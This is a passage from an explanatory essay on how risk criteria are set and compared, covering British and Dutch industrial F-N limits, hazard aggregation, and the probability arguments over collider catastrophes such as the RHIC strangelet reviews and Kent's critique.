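|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 100 million |
| One user over a year | About 1 in 27,000 |
| At least one harm somewhere in a day | More than 99.99% |
| Expected number of harms | 10 a day, or 3,650 a year |

If the acceptable level is "one in a million" but no unit is specified, the model passes easily when risk is measured per conversation and fails by a factor of about 36 when it is measured per user per year. The choice of unit also matters for minor harms. One post on a social media platform may barely affect a reader's mental health, but thousands of posts together might harm it.

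Regulators in older industries avoid the ambiguity by stating a unit, such as a flight hour in aviation or a year in nuclear power. Anyone who knows how much people use a product can then convert one unit into another. But the unit still determines whether a limit allows more deaths as use grows. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch university TU Delft, describes a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 of these cars, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, and if it sells 10 million, the number is 100. A limit per car allows this increase, while a limit on total deaths would require the maker of a popular car to build a safer one. The limit per car can be defended because each extra car also benefits its owner, but accident data cannot show which limit is right.

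### Plotting frequency against deaths

Regulators of chemical plants often use a curve to show how the probability of an accident varies with its size. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 5 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 60. The curve is at 11 in 10,000 for N up to 5, 1 in 10,000 for N from 6 to 60, and zero beyond that.

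The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it. According to TU Delft, such lines usually have the form F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ, where F(N) is the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C sets the height of the line and a sets its steepness. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a is 1, and a hundred times rarer if a is 2.

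Two regulators might both allow accidents with 10 or more deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year but set different limits for larger accidents. For 1,000 or more deaths, the regulator who sets *a* at 1 allows 1 in 10 million a year, while the one who sets it at 2 allows 1 in a billion.

Britain and the Netherlands have used lines with different slopes. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 framework of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a single point, treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from these installations to be just tolerable after improvements. The framework remains in force, and HSE has said it does not intend to change the principles.

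HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, extended this point into a line with *a* equal to 1. The Dutch line for a single industrial site has *a* equal to 2 and *C* equal to 0.001. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same line in Dutch nuclear regulation. It also notes that countries largely agree on the acceptable risk to an individual, often one in a million a year, but vary more in the limits they set for large accidents.

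| Deaths | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The Dutch line is a hundred times stricter than the British one at 10 deaths and ten thousand times stricter at 1,000, but Dutch plants are not necessarily thousands of times safer. The British line marks the most risk HSE would tolerate, and operators must reduce risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. The Dutch line was a reference value, not a hard legal limit, according to NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, and local authorities had to justify the risk even when a site was below it.

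Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two countries' regulation of major industrial accidents and was surprised to find that land use and levels of risk ended up very similar. This is evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that the method determines the verdict. One possible explanation is that the duty to do what is practicable, together with limits on the risk to each neighbour, influenced decisions more than the curves did.

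Ale also warns that criteria with the same number can measure different risks. In its planning advice, HSE does not object on safety grounds to new housing near chemical plants if the yearly risk to a resident is below one in a million, and the Dutch limit for new homes is also one in a million. But the Dutch figure is the probability of death for an unprotected person who never leaves the spot, while HSE's is the probability of receiving a dangerous dose or worse. Since a dangerous dose does not always kill, HSE's figure is stricter if everything else is equal.

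The calculation behind a curve also has to be the same for every site. The Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that different models of an accident's consequences can produce different risk levels for the same type of plant. The Netherlands responded by standardising the calculation, because it considered comparable results more important than results that are correct in absolute terms.

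The Dutch have since stopped requiring the curve. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that under a new Environment Act, authorities must still take into account the chance of ten or more deaths, but they may do so with maps of the areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach. The edge of each area depends on physical effects, so a fire's area ends where heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre, however improbable the fire is. The maps therefore give severity priority over probability. The distances are also partly a policy choice, since for planning purposes a toxic cloud area stops at 1,500 metres even when the calculated distance is greater.

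### Whether large accidents should count for more

Setting a at 2 gives extra weight to deaths that happen together. The usual justification is that people care more about one accident with 1,000 deaths than about 1,000 accidents with one death each. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions on safety measures should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A large accident can also do damage that the death count leaves out, such as destroying a community. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly argues that expected deaths may understate a global catastrophe, because rational people are usually averse to risk.

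TU Delft describes a formula, proposed by a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, that shows where the square could come from. For each type of activity, the committee wanted to limit the expected number of deaths per year in the whole country plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the number varies from year to year. Consider two systems that each have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year:

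1. One has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the committee's measure comes to 0.31.
2. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people. Its standard deviation is about 1, so the measure comes to 3.01, almost ten times as much.

(The textbook puts both standard deviations at about 0.1, because its formula uses the number of deaths where it should use the square of that number.)

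The standard deviation is roughly N × √P for an accident with probability P that kills N people. If N becomes ten times as large, P must become a hundred times smaller to keep the standard deviation the same, which gives a slope of 2. The formula also includes a policy factor, which is higher for voluntary activities such as mountain climbing and lower for risks that other people impose. With a policy factor of 0.03 and 1,000 sites in the country, it yields exactly the Dutch line for a single site. With 4,000 sites, the limit for each would be four times stricter. The limit for one site therefore depends on the assumed number of sites, just as the limit for one failure condition on Concorde depended on the British authority's assumption that there were a hundred.

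The objection to giving severe accidents extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. A site with a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of killing 10 people passes the Dutch line, while a site with a 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing 1,000 fails. But the site that passes has five times as many expected deaths, so money spent on the site that fails would save fewer people. Niehaus, of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that severe accidents cause only a small fraction of immediate accidental deaths. This strengthens the objection, although the fraction may be small partly because regulators have been strict about severe accidents.

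In its guidance for inspectors, HSE moved away from giving extra weight to large accidents. It reported that recent research had questioned the practice and made expected deaths its preferred measure. It then converted the British line into a single limit of 75,000 expected deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. This figure assumes that the largest possible accident kills 1,000 people. If the largest accident killed 10,000, the same line would give about 98,000. The lower limit, below which HSE expected less from operators, was 520, which matches a line a hundred times lower that stops at 100 deaths.

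Converting the line into a single number loses information about the size of accidents. Suppose the only possible accident at a plant would kill 100 people and has a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year. The expected harm is 0.05 deaths a year, which is within the upper limit. But the plant breaks the criterion from which HSE derived that limit, because an accident with more than 50 deaths is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE told inspectors to treat the calculated values only as an indication, which reduces the danger of relying on them in such cases.

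### Testing hazards singly or together

Many assessments test each hazard separately, but hazards that each pass can exceed the limit when added together, as airliner A showed. If a factory has ten hazards that each give a neighbour a one in a million chance of death per year, all ten pass a limit of five in a million, but their total is twice the limit.

An assessor who tests each hazard separately against a limit can make a hazard pass by dividing it into smaller ones. For example, a leaking pipe that gives the neighbour a risk of eight in a million fails, but if the assessor lists its two ends as separate hazards with a risk of four in a million each, both pass, although the pipe is unchanged. Adding up the risks prevents this, because the total is the same however finely the assessor divides the hazards.

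*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a paper on safety engineering, allows risks to be tested separately or together and leaves the choice partly to "the decision of those involved in the risk evaluation process". Separate tests let engineers divide a large problem into events that they can analyse and treat one at a time, as *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) explains in a discussion of defence systems. A risk matrix also encourages people to judge events separately because, according to TU Delft, it generally leaves out their cumulative effect. But the draft European standard prEN 18228 has a clause on the overall residual risk, so a provider cannot stop after judging each hazard separately.

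An assessor who adds risks together still has to decide which hazards to include. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as one whose risk an assessor considers as a whole. Its examples are all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Suppose a company's site has a 1 in 3,000 chance per year of an accident with 50 or more deaths, which exceeds the limit. If the company sells half the site to a competitor and each half has a 1 in 6,000 chance, both halves could meet the limit, even though the people next door are in the same danger as before. A similar problem arises over time if an AI developer assesses only the marginal risk of each new model, because many small increases can add up to a large risk.

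Adding risks also requires a common unit. HSE observes that this may require weights that have no agreed values, such as how the death of a child compares with that of an elderly person, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause. Testing each hazard separately avoids choosing these weights but ignores the total risk.

### Taking the worst harm instead of the sum

Some methods avoid the weights by reporting only the worst harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) used this rule to evaluate six small language models on 200 real patient questions. Three AI judges checked each answer for six kinds of risky language, including doses, overconfident claims, and instructions to change a treatment. They rated the severity of each from 0 to 5. For example, telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores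 1.

Doshi uses an answer's highest rating as its overall risk instead of adding its ratings together, because the ratings only rank severity. For the same reason, Krisper objects to multiplying the band numbers in a risk matrix.

The choice between the maximum and the sum can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer contains a single statement rated 4, and another contains a risky dose, a risky instruction and an overconfident claim, each rated 3. The first answer is worse by the maximum (4 against 3), but the second is worse by the sum (9 against 4). The maximum also stays the same if a developer removes two of the three lesser dangers or adds more of them. Doshi separately reports how many kinds of risky language each answer contains, to show how harms accumulate. This helps, but readers must still decide whether three moderate dangers are worse than one serious one.

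The evaluation still does some arithmetic with ranks, since it averages the three judges' ratings and then averages the scores across answers. The models' overall scores were nearly the same, between 1.24 and 1.43, but the separate categories showed differences that a developer looking only at the overall score would have missed. Two of the three models with medical training mentioned high-risk medicines less than comparable general models did, but made overconfident claims that the judges rated as more severe.

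### Total risk and who bears it

A total does not show how the risk is divided among people. HSE distinguishes between an equity-based criterion, which gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection, and a utility-based criterion, which compares the benefits of a safety measure with its costs. These two criteria can conflict.

| | Route past a village | Route past a city |
|---|---|---|
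| People exposed | 100 | 100,000 |
| Yearly risk of death for each | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.02 | 0.1 |

HSE's limit on the risk of death for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so only the village route is unacceptable. But the city route has five times as many expected deaths. Better estimates would not settle whether it is right to accept 0.08 more expected deaths a year to spare 100 villagers an unusually high risk. The company might avoid this choice by buying the villagers' houses, if the villagers were willing to sell.

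HSE uses both criteria. Equity matters most at the top of its scale, where a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and costs and benefits matter more lower down. HSE admits that its individual limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, the average risk of death at work in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Conflicts like the one over the pipeline may therefore be uncommon at the upper limit, although some workers may face much greater danger than the average for their industry.

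Averaging a risk over a whole population, including people who are not exposed to the same danger, can hide the greater risk that some people face. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas across the population of Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk.

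An employer could also meet a limit on individual risk without making the work safer. Suppose a job carries a 1 in 500 risk of death per year, twice HSE's limit for workers. If the employer replaces the worker every three months, each person faces a risk of only 1 in 2,000, but the expected number of deaths stays the same. HSE accounts for this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who works exactly forty hours a week, whose exposure does not fall when the employer replaces the staff.

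## How assessment methods treat very unlikely catastrophes

Some possible accidents would kill everyone on Earth. Nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases, and the death toll is so large that a tiny change in probability can change the expected deaths by thousands. Particle colliders are a useful test case for how methods handle such risks, because physicists have published both safety reviews and detailed criticism of those reviews.

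### The Moon and the supernovae

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That July, Scientific American printed a letter asking whether the machine could create a small black hole that would consume the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this in his reply but mentioned another hypothetical product, the strangelet, and newspapers began to write about disaster. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that the strangelet controversy apparently began with an attempt to calm fears about black holes. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

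A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make such a lump, and the lump must be negatively charged. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely.

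They also looked for evidence that did not rely on theory alone. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting iron in the Moon's soil for about 5 billion years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, a strangelet should have consumed the Moon by now. But few of these collisions closely resemble RHIC's, because gold is rare in cosmic rays and most of the nuclei arrive with less energy. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's.

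Suppose that collisions between iron nuclei count if they have at least RHIC's energy, and let *p* be the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The Moon has undergone the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions, after an allowance for strangelets that would break up in the soil, while RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. The Moon has therefore survived the equivalent of 100,000 ten-year runs, so the chance of a disaster in one run is probably no more than about 1 in 100,000. The table gives the results from the revised version of the review. Its last column multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive.

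| Collisions that count | Equivalent runs of the experiment | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, lower energy | 50 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron, lower energy | 500,000 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, RHIC's energy | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron, RHIC's energy | 1 | None | Up to 6 billion |

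The reviewers took the first row very seriously because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, a strangelet made in the collision could fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit something. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could come out slowly and survive. Dar and his co-authors, who worked at the European laboratory CERN, therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature:

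1. Two heavy cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets would stay in the surrounding gas until it formed a new star. The gas for one star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them.
2. A strangelet would consume the star and release more energy than a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars that is 10 billion years old, this would happen about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* times a year.
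3. Such a galaxy has fewer than about 5 supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would notice if strangelets added half as many again. This means that *p* is less than about 10⁻¹⁹.
4. RHIC makes 20 billion collisions a year, so the chance of a disaster is less than 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years."

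### Kent's arithmetic

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, showed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this conclusion does not follow. If the true risk were 2 in a billion a year, 500 million years of operation would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other review had a similar problem. Its first version gave bounds of 1 in 10,000 for the third row of the table and 2 in 100,000 for the second. These were weaker than the revised bounds, and the review said they left "a comfortable margin of error."

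After Kent objected, Busza and his colleagues removed this remark and wrote that they did not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

Kent's main argument uses expected harm. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people comes to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance comes to 60,000. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound on the probability by the world's population. Kent replied that, for anyone averse to risk, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and he thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment that was sure to kill 120 people.

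Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radiation. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five as representative, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's population of 6 billion gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, so he concluded that the yearly risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵. The supernova bound is about two million times higher than 10⁻¹⁵.

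This figure depends heavily on the policy Kent chose. HSE's limit for major industrial sites, extended in proportion to 6 billion deaths, would be about 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, and the Dutch limit, which gives extra weight to large accidents, would be about 3 × 10⁻²³. Neither limit was designed for catastrophes that kill everyone, but the supernova bound is higher than all three.

Kent also describes an earlier case in which a scientist named an acceptable level of risk without a method for estimating the actual risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The surviving analysis contains convincing arguments that ignition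 would not happen, but no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made up the number, which Bethe thought was far too large.

### The reply from theory

The Brookhaven reviewers replied to Kent that theory alone excludes the danger, because a disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to fail at once. Kent acknowledged that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He asked only whether the evidence from the Moon and supernovae would be enough by itself, as both groups had originally suggested. He did not dispute the theoretical arguments or try to assign them a probability.

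The figure of 120 deaths is therefore an upper bound, not an estimate. The evidence shows that the risk is probably no higher than 2 in 100 million, but it would look the same if the risk were zero. To get an estimate, an assessor has to add a judgment about the theory. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a one in a million chance that the theory is wrong in a way that allows dangerous strangelets, and that if it is, the evidence from the Moon still limits the chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000. Her estimate of the risk is at most 1 in 100 billion, or 0.06 expected deaths, compared with up to 60,000 under the lunar bound alone.

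This calculation assumes that a mistake in the theory would leave the lunar bound intact, which may be false, because the bound itself depends on theory about how strangelets would form, move and break up. If collisions made only slow strangelets, the Moon's survival would not be evidence about RHIC's safety. If strangelets also decayed after, say, a second, they could harm the Earth but would disappear from space long before a star formed, so the supernova bound would fail too. Busza and colleagues concede that under such assumptions no fully satisfactory bound from observation remains, though they call one assumption bizarre and the other highly contrived. They think this shows the pitfalls of worst-case analysis. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* treats the concession as a considerable change in their position.

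An assessor who makes the worst assumption at every step would have no upper bound on the probability of catastrophe to compare with the acceptable level, however high that level was. An assessor who relies on theory would approve the collider even if the acceptable level were zero.

### Best estimates and upper bounds

Suppose the government had announced in advance that RHIC could run if it would cause less than one expected death in ten years. The supernova bound and every bound in the table except the first would exceed that limit, but the physicist's estimate of 0.06 would meet it. The announcement would therefore have to specify whether to use a bound or an estimate.

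For evidence of this kind, Kent recommends asking whether one would still go ahead if the true risk were equal to the bound. This protects people against optimistic theorists, but it can stop something harmless because nobody has collected enough evidence. The National Academies warned about such caution in another field, writing that conservative estimates of uncertain risks may not protect health if people avoid those risks by exposing themselves more to known ones. At Brookhaven, the main drawback of waiting would have been slower progress in physics, and Kent thought that further theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have greatly lowered the bounds.

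A bound also depends on how much confidence the assessor wants. The lunar bounds correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not strong evidence against a risk of that size. An assessor who wanted 95% confidence would have to triple the bounds, raising a bound of 60,000 expected deaths to 180,000.

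### Probability cutoffs

Some methods leave out any event whose probability is below a fixed cutoff, a practice that philosophers call the *de minimis* principle. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, report proposed cutoffs as far apart as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Any exact number is arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a method should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but count one that is 0.001% higher. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a vague limit instead. This avoids false precision, but the result still depends on how the assessor divides up the risk, which is a more serious problem.

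Suppose assessors ignore any risk of death below a cutoff of one in a million, and a chemical gives each of 10 million people a 1 in 2 million chance of dying. Every person's risk is below the cutoff. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is 1 in 2,000, which the town council might also consider negligible. But about five deaths are expected nationwide, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that an assessor must consider the whole population over time, together with the other risks it faces. Applying a cutoff properly therefore requires more information than anyone has, even though a cutoff should save assessors work.

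Whether a collider passes a risk cutoff can depend on how the experiment is divided, but not on how the population is divided, because a disaster would kill everyone at once. With 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, a chance of only 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision would lead to one disaster on average. A cutoff of one in a million per collision would therefore allow a machine that was likely to destroy the Earth. The same cutoff applied to the full ten years would exclude the supernova bound but not the bound of 1 in 100,000 from the Moon.

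Another version of the principle compares an artificial risk with a natural one. People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Kent puts the natural risk at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. The supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ falls inside this range, so whether it passes depends on how likely people are to survive a 10-kilometre asteroid impact. Kent accepts that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but he does not see why one danger should justify adding another. If an industry killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, few would excuse it on the grounds that everyone dies eventually.

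Practitioners still find cutoffs useful. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), a reply to Aven and Seif, describes them as defending cutoffs as a practical way to handle risk. An engineer who reviews a thousand hazards can't analyze them all in detail, and a cutoff can do little harm if she has checked that the combined risk from the hazards she ignores is small. This check is hardest for speculative catastrophes, because one of them can account for nearly all the expected deaths.

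### Events that nobody has observed

An assessor might assign zero probability to an event because it has never happened. No one has seen a collider destroy a planet, so every new collider would pass under this rule. The choice of an acceptable level of risk would also be irrelevant, since zero is below any level.

The rule has a further weakness when the event would kill the people who keep the records. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model of a supervolcanic eruption. Suppose an eruption has an even chance of happening in some period, and humanity would survive only one in ten. Of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one that people survive, and 45 end with nobody left. Survivors would find traces of an eruption in 5 histories out of 55, or 9%, although the true rate is 50%, and they would find none at all if eruptions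 always killed everyone.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that particle colliders are safe, because people can only live on a planet that has survived. To avoid this bias, they looked at other planets and very old stars, which have not collapsed into strange matter. The survival of these bodies is informative as long as their destruction would not also have killed us.

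This doesn't work for another feared disaster, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if such bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth did, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes destroy a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. They took the Brookhaven review to suggest that colliders are at least a thousand times less dangerous than nature, so they put the yearly risk from colliders below 10⁻¹², which they called "reassuringly small".

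Kent disputed this in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed, early and late planets are equally likely to survive for a given time, so the danger cannot be inferred from the Earth's age. This objection is strong for strangelets and asteroids but weaker for the bubble, which would also stop planets from forming later. Kent added that under the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, colliders are ten times less dangerous than nature rather than a thousand times, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He also rejected the word "reassuringly", because 10⁻¹² is a thousand times the limit he had derived from radiation policy.

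### Future people

The figure of 60,000 expected deaths includes only people alive at the time. Destroying the Earth would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. Kent made a deliberately crude estimate of their number. If 10 billion people live at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be about 10¹⁷ future people. This is about ten million times the present population, and including them lowers his acceptable risk from 10⁻¹⁵ a year to 10⁻²².

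Even the strongest lunar bound, a risk of 2 in 100 billion, looks alarming when future lives count. That risk means 0.12 expected deaths if only living people count, which is below the government's hypothetical limit of one, but 2 million with 10¹⁷ future lives included.

Kent finds some support for counting these lives in the radiation board's guidelines, which give people in the future at least as much protection as people now. But the guidelines protect people who will exist from a hazard left by others. They do not imply that never being born is a loss to anyone, and Kent admits that it is hard to say who would bear this loss. He suggests asking whether it would be much worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so people who answer yes must highly value humanity's future. The choice of answer changes the acceptable probability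 by a factor of ten million, and no measurement could show which answer is right.

### Errors in the argument itself

A calculation can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is:

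P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. For her, the chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. Her overall estimate is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

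It is not pessimistic to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk assessment is seriously flawed. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospitals get 1–2% of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. In the physical sciences, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

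The supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the 2 in a billion figure it produces. Kent himself misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two in his published paper and did not correct it until 2015, though the mistake did not affect his conclusion.

When a report gives a catastrophe a probability close to zero, the true probability could be much higher but only slightly lower, even if the report is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A CERN physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that this figure is wrong must be vastly greater than the figure itself.

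The formula is a basic rule of probability, so the dispute is about which numbers to put into it. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The following table varies only this number, keeping the report's figure of one in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
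|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 6,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion | 6 |

An argument can contain a mistake even though its conclusion is true, so a physicist who thinks strangelets are almost certainly impossible would choose the last row. Ord and colleagues reply that few people have any real idea what the chance of disaster given an error should be, so anyone who sets it very low owes the public a reason. In the case of the LHC, if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the safety report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They found no plausible set of numbers that justified running the LHC without substantial further argument.

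Additional independent arguments can greatly reduce the chance that a safety conclusion is wrong. A 2008 analysis of black holes that the LHC might produce argued first that they would evaporate almost immediately, then that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and finally that neutral, stable ones able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments probably share some assumptions, though, so the true figure is likely higher.

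### Whether tiny probabilities should decide everything

Kent's and Ord's calculations both rely on expected harm, which critics think lets far-fetched dangers dominate every decision. Suppose somebody claims that a new bridge has a one in a trillion chance of causing human extinction in some unknown way. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. Even if the bridge would save 1,000 people by giving ambulances a faster route, expected harm would still count against building it. Anyone who wanted to stop a project could do so by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster.

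Ord and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of dropping a pencil. If an action has no plausible way of destroying the world, refraining from it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The same reply works for the bridge but less well for a collider, because physicists have described how a strangelet could consume the Earth, and nobody has described how leaving RHIC switched off could destroy it. But physics research might one day help to save humanity, and Kent accepts that the chance of this is not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. An assessor who takes such probabilities seriously would have to weigh a guess about the catastrophe against a guess about the benefit.

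*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection under its common name, "Pascal's mugging", and argues that it does not apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection for anyone who accepts those estimates.

Rejecting expected harm has costs too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is "reckless", "timid" or "non-transitive". Their argument is about gains, but a similar one works for deaths:

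1. Start with an accident that is certain to kill one person.
2. Compare it with an accident that is half as likely but would kill three times as many. Most people would probably consider the second one worse.
3. Repeat this 20 times. The result is a chance of about one in a million of killing 3.5 billion people.
4. If every accident in the series is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first.

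Another 16 steps lead to a 1 in 69 billion chance of losing 1.5 × 10¹⁷ lives. The reckless answer is to accept that every step makes the risk worse, and therefore to prefer one certain death to this remote possibility. The timid answer is to hold that, beyond some point, tripling the harm does not make up for halving the probability. The remaining option is to deny that if one risk is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first must be worse than the third. It is then unclear how a method could rank risks at all.

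The first two attitudes can both look foolish in everyday life. In Francis's *Summary* of the paper, a timid person runs out of toilet paper because he won't risk being killed by a car on the way to the shops, while a reckless one borrows £20,000 from a loan shark towards the cost of a party because he hopes to win the lottery. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) defends giving tiny probabilities their full weight. Wilkinson argues that anyone who refuses must accept stranger results, such as letting a choice today depend on events in ancient Egypt that it cannot affect.

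### Cutoffs, maximin and catastrophe-averse rules

Three kinds of rule avoid multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. A cutoff treats a probability as zero if it is small enough. *Maximin* selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A *catastrophe-averse* rule gives priority to preventing catastrophes. In its strictest form, it selects the option that makes a catastrophe least likely and uses other harms only to break ties.

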